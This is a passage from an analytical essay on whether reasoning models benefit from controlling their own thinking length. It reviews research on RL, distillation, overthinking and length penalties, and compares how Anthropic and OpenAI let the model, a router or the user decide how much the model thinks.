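If RL changes only a few decisions, a full run of RL may be an inefficient way to find them. Akgül and colleagues tested this with a method called ReasonMaxxer. Before training starts, the base model writes all the attempts the method will use, 20 at each of 150 maths problems, and a program checks the answers. The method keeps 50 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. It then trains a small add-on to the model that makes tokens from correct attempts more likely and tokens from wrong attempts less likely, but only at positions where the base model was uncertain. Everywhere else, it keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

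For Qwen2.5-7B, ReasonMaxxer raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 70.6%. Two publicly available RL-trained versions of the same model scored 65.6% and 73.2%. Akgül and colleagues estimate that ReasonMaxxer cost $5 and the RL versions $600 and $6,300.

The paper presents this method as an alternative to RL. It takes less compute than the usual procedure but keeps the parts of RL that matter for the third claim, that systems learn to choose through reinforcement learning. The model learns from its own attempts, an automatic check supplies the reward, and the formula for GRPO's advantage sets the weight of each attempt. In an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, training only on the correct attempts raised the score from 29.8% to 39.8%, while training on both correct and incorrect attempts raised it to 50.2%, about the same as RL. The model gained about as much from learning what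 to avoid as from copying its own successes.

The largest models in these experiments have only 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests are mathematics problems with short answers. On the programming exercises in HumanEval, Wang and colleagues' opening didn't help Qwen3-14B. The training runs were also short (460 steps in Zhang and colleagues' case), so the results, like Yue and colleagues', may not apply to R1-Zero. The leading developers don't publish their base models, so nobody outside can repeat the hybrid experiment on them. The finding that RL changes a few percent of tokens therefore describes small models early in training, and may not hold for o3.

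### What imitation can pass on

Whether DeepSeek's distilled models, which had no RL of their own, count against the third claim depends on what imitation passes on.

Akgül and colleagues compared a teacher and student that differed only by RL. They trained an add-on with under 0.5% of the base model's parameters to imitate the RL-trained version of the same model on 100 problems. With the add-on, the base model matched the RL model on MATH-500 and GSM8K for all four pairs they tried. The gains from these RL runs could therefore be copied with little data and few added parameters.

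A model distilled from a stronger teacher also gains skills, as the one Yue and colleagues tested did. That would explain why Venhoff and colleagues' method recovered so little of the distilled models' gain. A large gain from distillation is therefore poor evidence that controlling computation is valuable, because better control is only part of what the student learns.

Imitation may also pass on control that suits the teacher better than the student. Suppose a large teacher always gets 17 times 24 right, and so never rechecks it, while a small student often writes 398. The student learns from the teacher's text to trust the first result where it should check. RL on the student's own attempts would reward checking there. If so, distilled models should still improve with RL, and Akgül and colleagues report that they do. The version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen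 model scored 43.6% on MATH-500, and 53.6% after one group had trained it further with RL. ReasonMaxxer raised it to 66.2%. However, Venhoff and colleagues measured 78.6% for the same distilled model, so something in Akgül and colleagues' test, possibly a tighter length limit, was holding it back. The further training may have taught it mainly to finish within the limit.

In every case so far with a published recipe, the imitation traces back to a model that learned by RL. The third claim therefore still holds as a claim about where the behaviour originated.

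The origin is becoming harder to establish because base models now learn from reasoning text too. The data for Olmo-3's mid-training, a late stage before any RL, include synthetic reasoning traces, chains of thought written by other models. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" opens 83% of them. To test whether this is why the word works, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of the data and repeated the mid-training. The resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its responses opened with "Chicken". A model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% with the same opening, and tended to invent problems about chicken nuggets. An opening word can therefore work whatever its meaning if it appeared before worked reasoning in the training data.

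This changes what the experiments with base models can show. When two tokens make Olmo-3-7B perform like an RL-trained model, some of its skill may come from the models that wrote those traces, which may well have been trained with RL themselves. The base model could then seem not to need RL because it has already imitated a model that did. Llama-3.1-8B is less likely to have this problem, since Meta released it before o1, and it is the model that the fixed openings didn't help. Wang and colleagues add that other groups have reported limited gains from RL on Llama models, and larger ones after further pretraining on mathematics. A model may need to have seen such material before RL can help it much, whether people or other models wrote it.

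## Whether models choose well how long to think

Control over its own computation helps a model only if the model uses it well. It can then save a lot of computation, as the route planner did. If nine questions need 100 tokens of thinking each and a tenth needs 10,000, a model that chooses perfectly uses 10,900 tokens, while giving every question enough tokens for the hardest one uses 100,000.

A model that chooses badly how long to think can do worse than one with a fixed budget. For example, on a test with nine easy questions and one hard one, a model that keeps rechecking the easy questions and abandons the hard one halfway might spend 5,000 tokens on each. It would use 50,000 tokens and get nine right. A fixed budget of 100 tokens per question would also get nine right, using 1,000 tokens in total.

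DeepSeek found that R1 thinks for longer on harder problems, so it adjusts its thinking time in the right direction. That isn't enough to establish the first of the four claims, that a system which chooses its computation beats one that doesn't when both use the same amount.

### Thinking past the answer

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, measured how much models write after reaching the right answer. They gave the MATH-500 problems to three models: a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a version of it with further RL, and Qwen3-8B. They split each response into steps and found that in over half of the samples, the model kept going after the step where the correct answer first appeared. In one response, the answer appeared after 500 tokens and the model wrote another 452. The two stronger models did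 not do substantially better than the weakest.

Some of this extra text is useful. A model has no access to the correct answer, so it can't predict whether a check will confirm a right answer or catch a wrong one, such as the 398 in the multiplication example. Counting everything after the first correct answer as waste therefore exaggerates the problem.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, tested whether a reasoning model thinks longer than it needs to. They used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which wrote an average of 2,391 tokens per MATH-500 problem. They cut each chain of thought short and added a sentence telling the model that it had enough information to answer. Given the first 75% of the chain, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had originally solved. With half the chain it solved about three quarters of them, and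 with a quarter of the chain nearly half. Some wrong answers also became right.

The researchers conclude that later steps contribute little, but the losses from cutting them matter more than that suggests. The model solves 92% of MATH-500 with full chains. If shortening the chains loses just 5% of those correct answers, that lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, and the model would have to correct more than half of its wrong answers to make up the difference. Stopping at 75% of a chain also requires knowing in advance how long the full chain would be.

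Thinking is most clearly wasted on easy questions. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with and without thinking on the 1,319 grade-school math problems of GSM8K. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% without thinking and 18.0% with it. The low score is weak evidence about the quality of the thinking, since 98.6% of the thinking responses hit the limit and the few that finished were all correct. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the two modes were about equally accurate, but thinking used an average of 744 tokens, almost five times the 153 used when answering directly.

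### Stopping too early, and where length matters

It is harder to show that models think too little. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models dropped promising approaches too soon or were reluctant to revise a first answer. Another study it cites found that models overthought easy questions and underthought hard ones.

He and colleagues had Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters answer each GSM8K and MATH-500 question 64 times to find out where response length matters. They called a question easy if a model solved it in more than 75% of its attempts and hard if it solved it in 25% or fewer. On easy and hard questions, accuracy hardly depended on length. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses, or slightly below it, and much shorter or longer responses did worse. Two small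 models from Google's Gemma-4 family and a distilled Llama model showed broadly the same pattern, though less clearly in places.

The failures of very short responses are consistent with underthinking but don't prove it. The researchers compared responses that the models happened to write and didn't test whether lengthening a short one would have corrected it.

The group of questions where length matters is also small. The counts that He and colleagues give for easy and hard questions leave these numbers in between:

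| Model | Partially solvable, GSM8K | Partially solvable, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82 of 1,319 (6.2%) | 36 of 500 (7.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 of 1,319 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 1,319 (1.9%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |

On these tests, better choices of length would change accuracy on only a few percent of questions, and nearly all the benefit would be in saved tokens. The middle group is probably larger on harder tests. Models might also solve some of the hard questions with more than the 16,384 tokens allowed.

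Harder questions don't always warrant more thought, because the model may be unable to solve them. In the opening example, using 10,000 tokens on the hard question makes sense because the model can solve it. If it couldn't, the best choice would be to stop after 100 tokens and say it can't answer.

Zeng and colleagues found that longer answers to the same question are often the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues cite work on AIME 2025 problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. On 72% of these problems, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. They also cite a test on two mathematics contests in which the shortest of QwQ-32B's responses scored 2 points higher than a randomly chosen one and used 31% fewer tokens. An external rule of taking the shortest response therefore improved on the lengths that the model chose.

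### Newer and larger models

Most of these measurements come from models with under 10 billion parameters. The more recent *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports substantial overthinking in all six models it covers, on competition mathematics, science questions and programming. The amount also varied between attempts by the same model at the same question, so some of the variation in reasoning length is due to chance rather than the question's difficulty.

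A leading model can choose well how long to think when the right amount of work is clear. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tests models on artificial problems, such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a string, where theory predicts that the necessary thinking grows roughly in proportion to the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was almost perfect at every level of reasoning effort, and its token use grew roughly as predicted. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more tokens on the symbol-counting problem and was less accurate. These problems need little judgement about when to stop, though, because a model that counts through a string has finished when it reaches the end.

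Models often choose their own length of thinking, whatever the user requests. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Its accuracy on GSM8K was the same at every requested length. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 thinking tokens whether its limit was 1,000 or 20,000, and suggests that the model converges on the optimal length. That conclusion is too strong, because the results show only that a higher limit didn't help, and 300 tokens might have worked just as well.

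People can still get better answers from current models by making them think more. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, quotes DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, for about 2.5 times as many output tokens. On a coding benchmark from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the score of the company's GLM-5.3 model rose from 31.4% to 34.5% when it used about 75,000 tokens per task instead of 50,000. So these models sometimes think too little as well as too much. At the lower settings they miss some questions they could have solved, and a person decides whether those answers are worth the extra tokens.

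### Putting a price on a token

Gwern anticipated overthinking in a footnote to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, writing that a network trained only to minimise error will "spend as much time as possible" on every problem, so its designers must penalise each step. Graves used such a penalty on each pass, but R1-Zero's reward had none. Developers have since tried adding one.

The simplest way is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the length of the response and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length in training, the reward becomes

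$$r = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}.$$

With a maximum of 6,144 tokens, a correct response gets a reward of 0.84 if it uses 1,000 tokens and 0.19 if it uses 5,000. This can discourage good reasoning. Suppose a model makes four correct attempts at a question, three with 1,000 tokens and one with 5,000. The average reward is 0.67, so GRPO gives the long attempt a negative advantage and makes it less likely. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, warn that this pressure can push a model into not thinking at all.

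He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with this penalty. Qwen3-4B's responses at first became shorter without losing accuracy, but later they grew longer again, mainly because the wrong answers got longer. The researchers suspect that constant pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, which led to incoherent text. When they rewarded length instead, the models wrote more, but the increase later in training tended to come with repetition.

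Their alternative, named CARE, lets the model's own attempts set the direction of the price. It sorts 16 attempts at a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$r_i = y_i + d\,\frac{L_i}{L_{\max}},$$

where $d$ is $-1$ if the shorter half was more accurate, $+1$ if the longer half was, and 0 if they tied. If six of the shorter attempts are correct but only three of the longer ones, training charges for length on that question. The direction can change as the model improves. It's a noisy signal, however. When the researchers recalculated $d$ from a random eight of the 16 attempts, it matched the original only about three quarters of the time on questions where the original wasn't zero.

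Han and colleagues address a different problem. RL can reinforce only what a model sometimes does, and reasoning models almost never think briefly. Of 500 answers that one model gave to a single mathematics problem, hardly any were under 1,000 tokens. Their method, JET, creates short attempts. During training, a program cuts the model's chains of thought at several points, tells the model to answer, and adds the results to the group of attempts. Correct answers earn a bonus, which is larger for shorter ones, and wrong answers earn none.

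JET sometimes made a model think for longer. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 468 tokens and 76.0% accuracy to 605 tokens and 83.8%. That model may have been thinking too little about easy problems, although the training could also have improved its arithmetic.

### Stopping points that ordinary sampling misses

Huang and colleagues claim that reasoning models have an implicit ability to tell when to stop, but that the usual ways of training and running them obscure it. They mean that a model gives high probability to short, good chains of thought, even though it rarely writes them when it picks one token at a time.

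They tested this with a search that, after each token, keeps the four versions of a chain with the highest average probability per token. Averaging matters because, as Talwar and colleagues found, ranking by total probability favours answers too short to contain any reasoning. The search ends when the marker that closes the thinking appears. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 got 84% right with ordinary sampling, using 3,419 tokens per response. With the search, it got 92% right, using 2,609 tokens. When the marker appeared in a version the search had kept, it was usually the token the model rated most probable.

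This is weaker evidence for the claim than it first appears. The same model scored 91.6% on all 500 problems elsewhere in the study, so the 84% baseline looks low. The search may also succeed by finding chains with fewer mistakes, which has little to do with timing. Nor does it save tokens, because generating four versions of a 2,609-token response takes about 10,400. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures token use more strictly, counting every token a method generates, including those for temporary answers and checks.

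Training can teach a model to produce the kind of answer the search finds without running the search, which removes the extra computation. In SAGE-RL, Huang and colleagues replace two of the eight attempts at each question with attempts found by a similar search, which compares whole steps instead of tokens. The reward has no term for length. The table compares the three methods with ordinary RL. For JET, the ordinary RL used an algorithm similar to GRPO, and for the other two it rewarded only correct answers.

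| Method and test | Before training | Ordinary RL | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE: Qwen3-4B, average of four mathematics tests | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
| JET: 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, average of five mathematics tests | 58.9%, 4,765 tokens | 61.1%, 3,822 | 63.3%, 2,710 |
| SAGE-RL: Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 73.2%, 15,920 tokens | 72.8%, 10,573 | 73.5%, 8,975 |

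Ordinary RL also shortened the responses in all three rows, which one wouldn't expect from Gwern's footnote. The maximum response length in training may explain this. He et al. set it at 6,144 tokens, about half of what Qwen3-4B used on contest problems. An attempt that reached the limit before finishing earned no reward, so the limit acted as a crude penalty on length.

The new methods then saved another 11% to 29% of the tokens. They also improved accuracy over ordinary RL by 0.7 to 2.6 points, though this may have less to do with judgement about how long to think than with finishing within the token limit. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 12,968 tokens on AIME 2025 against a test limit of 16,384, so it probably hit the limit on many problems.

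### Deciding whether to think at all

Xu and colleagues gave the model a simpler choice, to think or to answer directly, which it makes with its first token. They first trained Qwen2.5 base models to imitate both kinds of response, then used RL to teach them when to use each. They gave correct short answers a small bonus without penalising correct long ones. They also gave the first token more weight in training, because it would otherwise have very little influence in a response of 10,000 tokens.

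The share of questions that the 7-billion-parameter model answered without thinking shows what RL added.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 45.2% | 42.5% | 40.4% |
| Imitation, then RL | 77.6% | 12.5% | 9.6% |

After imitation, the model skipped thinking about as often on olympiad-qualifying problems as on much easier ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter version even skipped it more often on AIME 2024 than on MATH-500. After RL, the model skipped thinking more often on easier problems. This is good evidence for the third claim, that systems learn to choose through reinforcement learning, at least for this decision. Compared with a version that always thinks, the larger model was 3.6 points more accurate on average across the three tests and used 43.9% fewer tokens.

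### Chosen and fixed lengths at equal cost

The direct test of the first claim would measure the average number of tokens a model uses when it chooses how long to think, give a second model that same number on every question, and compare their accuracy. Few studies do anything like this. The second model needs to be trained to think for that fixed length. Imposing a limit on a model trained to choose its own length, as in *The Coupling Tax* or the budget forcing of s1, isn't a fair test because the limit interrupts the model in the middle of a thought.

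In Xu and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the version that always thinks scored 90.6% with 8,309 tokens, and the version that never thinks scored 75.1% with 1,890. A program that chose between them at random, skipping thinking on 77.6% of questions, would score roughly 78.6% with 3,328 tokens. The model that chose for itself scored 92.4% with 3,403. Most of the 14-point difference between the last two could come from choosing the right questions to think about.

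On AIME 2024, the same calculation gives about 60.6% with 27,500 tokens, while the trained model scored 69.2% with 17,762. The trained model skipped thinking on only an eighth of those problems, so skipping can't account for much of the difference. RL must also have made its thinking shorter and better, which makes the MATH-500 comparison harder to interpret too.

*Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025) compares a model that chooses how long to think with one properly trained to think for a fixed length, though on a very small scale. Both are versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that reasons by feeding its internal state back into itself instead of writing words. In the first, a small added unit decides after each step whether to continue, much like the halting unit Graves built. The fixed-length version always took six steps and scored 49.7% on grade-school problems.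 After RL with a penalty on length, the other version averaged fewer than two steps and scored 50.1%.

The model that chose its number of steps matched the fixed-length model with 71% fewer steps, but Ning and colleagues didn't train a fixed-length model to take two steps, which might have done as well. A second version, which began with a number of steps that varied by problem, saw its score fall from 51.4% to 48.1% when RL reduced its steps. Ning and colleagues also mention that an earlier method of this kind used a constant length after a learned stopping rule was found to work about as well. Fojo and colleagues reported much the same about Graves's network.

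Choosing badly how long to think can also give worse results than splitting the same total number of tokens equally among questions. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a small separate network predicts which questions will gain most from more thinking, and a program distributes the tokens accordingly. This beat an equal split when the budget averaged 16 to 96 tokens per question. It did worse with larger budgets, because the predictions weren't accurate enough and an equal share was already sufficient for most questions.

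*$R^3$-Bench* (2026) comes closest to testing the models' own judgement directly. It asks six models to divide one budget among six problems, at two levels of pressure on the budget. It compares each model's score with an equal split and with the best split in hindsight, calculated from what the model solved when it worked on each problem separately. The best split would have solved an average of 1.16 more problems out of six. The models tended to spend tokens on problems in the order they appeared, regardless of what each was worth. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gives models a token budget and a list of questions with a stated score for each, and also concludes that reasoning models fail to ration their computation.

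Hindsight exaggerates the gap that a real rule could close, since some of the separate successes were probably lucky. The models may also have had little training in sharing a budget, because users usually ask one question at a time. But the equal split doesn't depend on hindsight in the same way and needs no judgement about the problems, and it still beat the models' own allocation in some cases.

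## What developers and customers have chosen

Reasoning models are imperfect at judging how long to think, but companies sell them anyway, and each company has had to decide whether the customer, a separate program or the model itself controls this. These decisions test the fourth claim, that competition spreads systems that choose their own computation because choosing it makes them better at answering. If the claim is right, developers should leave the decision to the model more over time, and customers should prefer products that work this way.

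### From budgets to effort levels at Anthropic

On Claude models up to version 4.5, a programmer who wanted extended thinking had to set a thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens for each request. Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* suggests starting near that minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 tokens or more for complex ones. The budget was a target, and Claude might stop well before reaching it. The model therefore already had some control over how long it thought, but it couldn't skip thinking when a budget was set.

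With adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced for developers with its 4.6 models, Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much, so developers no longer have to set a thinking budget. The 4.6 models still accept budgets, though Anthropic discourages them. From version 4.7 on, requests that set a budget return an error.

Customers now have an effort setting instead. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls it "soft guidance" and lists five levels. At the lowest, Claude skips thinking for simple tasks. At "high", the default on most models, it almost always thinks, so it mostly decides how much to think rather than whether to. Anthropic set the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 one level lower, at "medium", where the model may skip thinking on simple queries.

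Customers can also steer the model in words, for instance by adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message. This is more practical than changing the effort level in the middle of a conversation, which makes much of Anthropic's processed copy of the earlier text unusable, so that text has to be processed again. Anthropic suggests that a program running an agent could add such a sentence at planning steps and ask for direct answers at routine confirmations. The program would then make part of the decision that adaptive thinking was supposed to leave to the model.

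AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud computing business, claims that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget. AWS sells the product, and the page gives no measurements. Claude could also stop early in the older mode, so the comparison is between two systems that both choose how long to think, and a test of the first claim needs one that doesn't. The claim also concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which can think between tool calls only in adaptive mode. If the model does better on long agent tasks with adaptive thinking, the reason may be that it can consider each result before its next step, rather than that it judges how much thought a question deserves.

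Anthropic's decision still supports the fourth claim to some degree. A leading developer replaced a budget that customers set with the model's own judgement, and recommends the result for work that mixes trivial and complex requests, which is roughly Gwern's reason for expecting adaptive systems to win. But customers who move to a newer model get adaptive thinking whether or not they want it, so their use of it isn't evidence that they prefer it. Some probably have reason to prefer budgets, since Anthropic concedes that budgets remain useful for customers who need predictable response times or precise control over costs.

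### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to take the decision about when to use deeper reasoning away from ChatGPT users. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of several models with a router, which switched to deeper reasoning for questions it classified as needing it. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune that the idea of combining models this way dates from around 2018, and that outsiders can't rule out that GPT-4 had a router too.

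The router had a large effect on how many people used reasoning models. Sam Altman gave figures shortly after the launch, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* repeats:

| | Use of reasoning models before the router | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

The "before" column is more informative, because the router made the choice afterwards and the later rise is therefore weak evidence of demand. When users chose for themselves, hardly any free users picked a reasoning model, and most people paying $20 a month didn't either. They may not have wanted one, or they may not have known one was there. The Decoder points out that most users are unaware that ChatGPT contains different models with different abilities.

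Many users disliked the new arrangement, partly because of the routing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that frequent users also complained that GPT-5 had less personality. OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Altman expected that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

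Four months after the launch, OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and from subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. From 11 December 2025 these users got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the reason as "to maximize choice", and the company told the magazine WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience. According to The Decoder, an unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Gizmodo emphasises another explanation, that reasoning models are expensive to run.

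If people left because they disliked waiting, they preferred a quick answer to a better one in the largest market for such systems, which would be direct evidence against the fourth claim. If OpenAI was mostly saving money, the withdrawal reflects who pays for the thinking more than whether users want it, since free users pay nothing for a long answer and OpenAI pays for all of it. Both motives probably played a part, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

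The complaint about waiting has some independent support, because OpenAI also cut thinking time for people who had asked for a thinking model. On 10 January 2026 it lowered two settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying that "users prefer faster responses", and on 3 February it made another small cut to the Standard setting. It had also lowered the Extended setting in January by mistake, and restored it. Gwern's economic argument starts from the observation that a process is slow if it has to wait for a person. In a chat the person waits for the machine, so the same pressure for speed works against a model that thinks for a long time.

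### What remains of automatic switching

After December, paying users kept automatic switching, but OpenAI gradually made it less prominent. In March 2026 it moved the setting into a configuration menu. In June it replaced the names of the thinking settings with levels called Medium, High and Extra High, alongside Instant, and let users decide whether Instant could switch to Medium automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, which describes the arrangement at about that time, automatic switches didn't count towards a user's limit on Thinking messages, so people still had a reason to leave switching on. In August OpenAI added a slider for the amount of thought and, for free users, a button marked Think.

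As of the end of October 2026, ChatGPT users choose a thinking level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The Business plan still has a setting that lets ChatGPT decide by itself to think more, but individual subscribers can no longer use it on the web. The table compares this arrangement with earlier ones and with Anthropic's.

| Product | Who decides whether the model thinks | What the customer can set |
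|---|---|---|
| Claude up to 4.5, extended thinking on | Nobody, since it always thinks | A token budget |
| Claude 4.7 and later | The model | An effort level |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | The router | Soon, a choice of Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| ChatGPT Free and Go, from December 2025 | The user | Thinking or no thinking |
| ChatGPT Plus and Pro on the web, October 2026 | The user | A thinking level |
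| ChatGPT Business, October 2026 | The user, or ChatGPT if the automatic setting is on | A thinking level and the automatic setting |

So Anthropic has moved towards letting the model decide whether to think, while OpenAI has moved towards letting the user decide. Their customers may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's documentation addresses programmers, who often send requests in bulk and can't look at each one, while a person typing into ChatGPT knows whether the question is idle or important.

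They differ less on how long a model should think. An effort or thinking level sets how much the model tends to think, and the model determines the length for each question. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it reported that the Thinking version adapted its thinking time more precisely and that even the Instant version used "light adaptive reasoning" on tougher questions. In October 2026 one model, GPT-6 Sol, ran every level from Instant to Extra High, whereas the router had switched between a fast model and a slow one. Removing the router therefore left the model in control of how long it thought.

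With GPT-6, OpenAI also tried a different way to deal with users' impatience. The model can begin to answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add to the answer as it goes. If this works, users will no longer have to choose between a quick response and a considered one, and the case against long thinking in chat will be weaker than it was in December 2025.

### Why the router is only a partial test

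A router is a separate component that reads the question, picks a model and then does nothing further. The reasoning model it picks may have a good deal of control over its own computation, but not over whether it receives the question.

A question's difficulty often becomes clear only during the work. "Is 8,051 a prime number?" is short and looks quick to answer. A model that tests divisors finds that 3, 7, 11 and 13 fail, and can continue until it reaches 83, which works (83 × 97 = 8,051). The router has to judge difficulty from the question alone, as did the small network in *Predictive Scheduling*.

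The router and the models could reasonably be counted as a single system that chose its own computation, and Gwern's essay would probably count them that way, given how broadly it draws the boundary of an agent. The system that failed guessed the difficulty beforehand, made people wait when it chose the slow model, and cost more to run. A model that decides for itself as it works could avoid the guessing, but it would still have the problems of waiting and cost, and the reports attribute the withdrawal to these two problems. The router's withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about how well models choose, and somewhat better evidence that people who use free chatbots place a low value on better answers when they have to wait for them.

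### Google and Alibaba

Google let users of Gemini 2.5 Flash limit thinking tokens, though raising the limit made little difference in the *TimeStampEval* tests. Google has gone further than Anthropic with its more capable models. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared models with and without thinking, and found no non-thinking version of the Gemini models it tested. But Google also sells a small model, Flash-Lite, which *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) classes as non-reasoning.

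Alibaba's Qwen team did the reverse when it followed the hybrid Qwen3 with separate thinking and non-thinking models. This is an awkward case for the fourth claim, because the team couldn't get one model to judge well enough how much thought a prompt needed. It returned that choice to customers, who now make it by picking a model. Anthropic's later models suggest that this engineering failure needn't be permanent.

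### What thinking costs the customer

Developers bill thinking tokens at the same rate as answer tokens. Since a model usually writes far more thinking tokens, customers who pay by the token pay mostly for text they may never read.

*The Embedder's Dilemma* tested several language models on tasks from a benchmark normally used to evaluate embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

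| Model | Thinking tokens | Answer tokens | Cost of both | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.6 million | 1.8 million | $124.21 | $154.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.3 million | 1.8 million | $48.30 | $55.87 |

By these figures, thinking made up about two thirds of the bill for Pro and over three quarters for Flash. Flash costs about a quarter as much per token, but it thought for longer, so its total was more than a third of Pro's. A customer who compared only the prices per token would have underestimated Flash's cost relative to Pro's. Across all the reasoning models tested in the paper, thinking accounted for 28% to 81% of the cost.

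Wani and colleagues found a higher share, with thinking making up a median of 94.7% of the cost of each reasoning run. The two results are compatible, because the embedding tasks involved about 40 million input tokens for each Gemini model, which customers also pay for. A short maths problem has almost no input, so nearly the whole bill is for thinking.

Is it worth the money? Wani and colleagues, who work for the computer maker Lenovo, propose a score for this. If $a$ is accuracy in percent and $n$ is the average number of tokens a model generates, the score is

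$$\frac{a_{\text{thinking}} - a_{\text{plain}}}{n_{\text{thinking}}/n_{\text{plain}}}.$$

The break-even point for thinking is set by convention at a score of 1, which a model gets if it gains five percentage points by writing five times as many tokens. A hospital may value a point of accuracy far more than a company that sorts customer emails does, so this threshold can't determine what either should buy. The score is more useful for comparing tasks. Across seven benchmarks, thinking scored highest on the 2025 AIME, and programming and instruction-following also averaged above 1. It scored poorly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on GPQA, even though both are hard tests. That agrees with the earlier finding that thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned.

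The top effort settings gained especially little accuracy for the extra tokens they used. Moving GPT-5.5 from its "high" setting to the next one up raised its accuracy on GPQA by 0.3 points, less than one question in the set of 198, and took about 1.7 times as many tokens by the researchers' measure. In every model family with several settings, extra tokens brought smaller gains beyond a moderate level, and accuracy sometimes fell.

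Wani and colleagues conclude that customers should switch thinking on by type of task. If they are right, a system that thinks only when the benefit justifies the cost would save money, which is the best commercial argument for giving a model agency over its own computation. But their recommendation is a rule for people to apply. A company that uses one program for contest-style mathematics and another for looking up facts can set the effort once for each and get much of the saving without relying on the model's judgement. That judgement is worth more when the two kinds of request arrive mixed together, the case Anthropic mentions.

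### What the traffic on OpenRouter can show

Developers rarely publish how many of their customers use thinking. The best outside view comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models from different companies. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025, in *State of AI*. They work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they are independent of the companies that make the models but not of OpenRouter.

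Reasoning models' share of tokens can overstate how often people choose them, because OpenRouter counts a model's thinking tokens as part of its output. Suppose nine people each ask an ordinary model a question and it writes 500 tokens each time, while a tenth person asks a reasoning model, which writes 5,000. The reasoning model then has 53% of the output tokens but only 10% of the questions. A rising share of tokens could mean that more people are choosing reasoning models, or only that the models have started to think for longer.

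Counting use by model is also difficult because many models can either reason first or answer directly. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an independent study of the same platform, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the most input per day of any model in its sample. Customers had to switch on that model's thinking, and the count doesn't show how many did. The model with the most output at the time was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap chat model that answers directly, even though counting output favours models with long answers.

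The figures for open models have the same problem. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, together accounted for over half of the tokens that went to open models in late 2024 and early 2025. Only R1 is a reasoning model, so the combined figure can't separate demand for reasoning from demand for a good, cheap model. By late 2025 no single open model had more than a quarter of that traffic. New models often won a large share within weeks, which Aubakirova and colleagues take as a sign that customers find it easy to switch. This gives some support to the fourth claim's mechanism, at least, because competition can spread a better design only if customers are willing to move to it.

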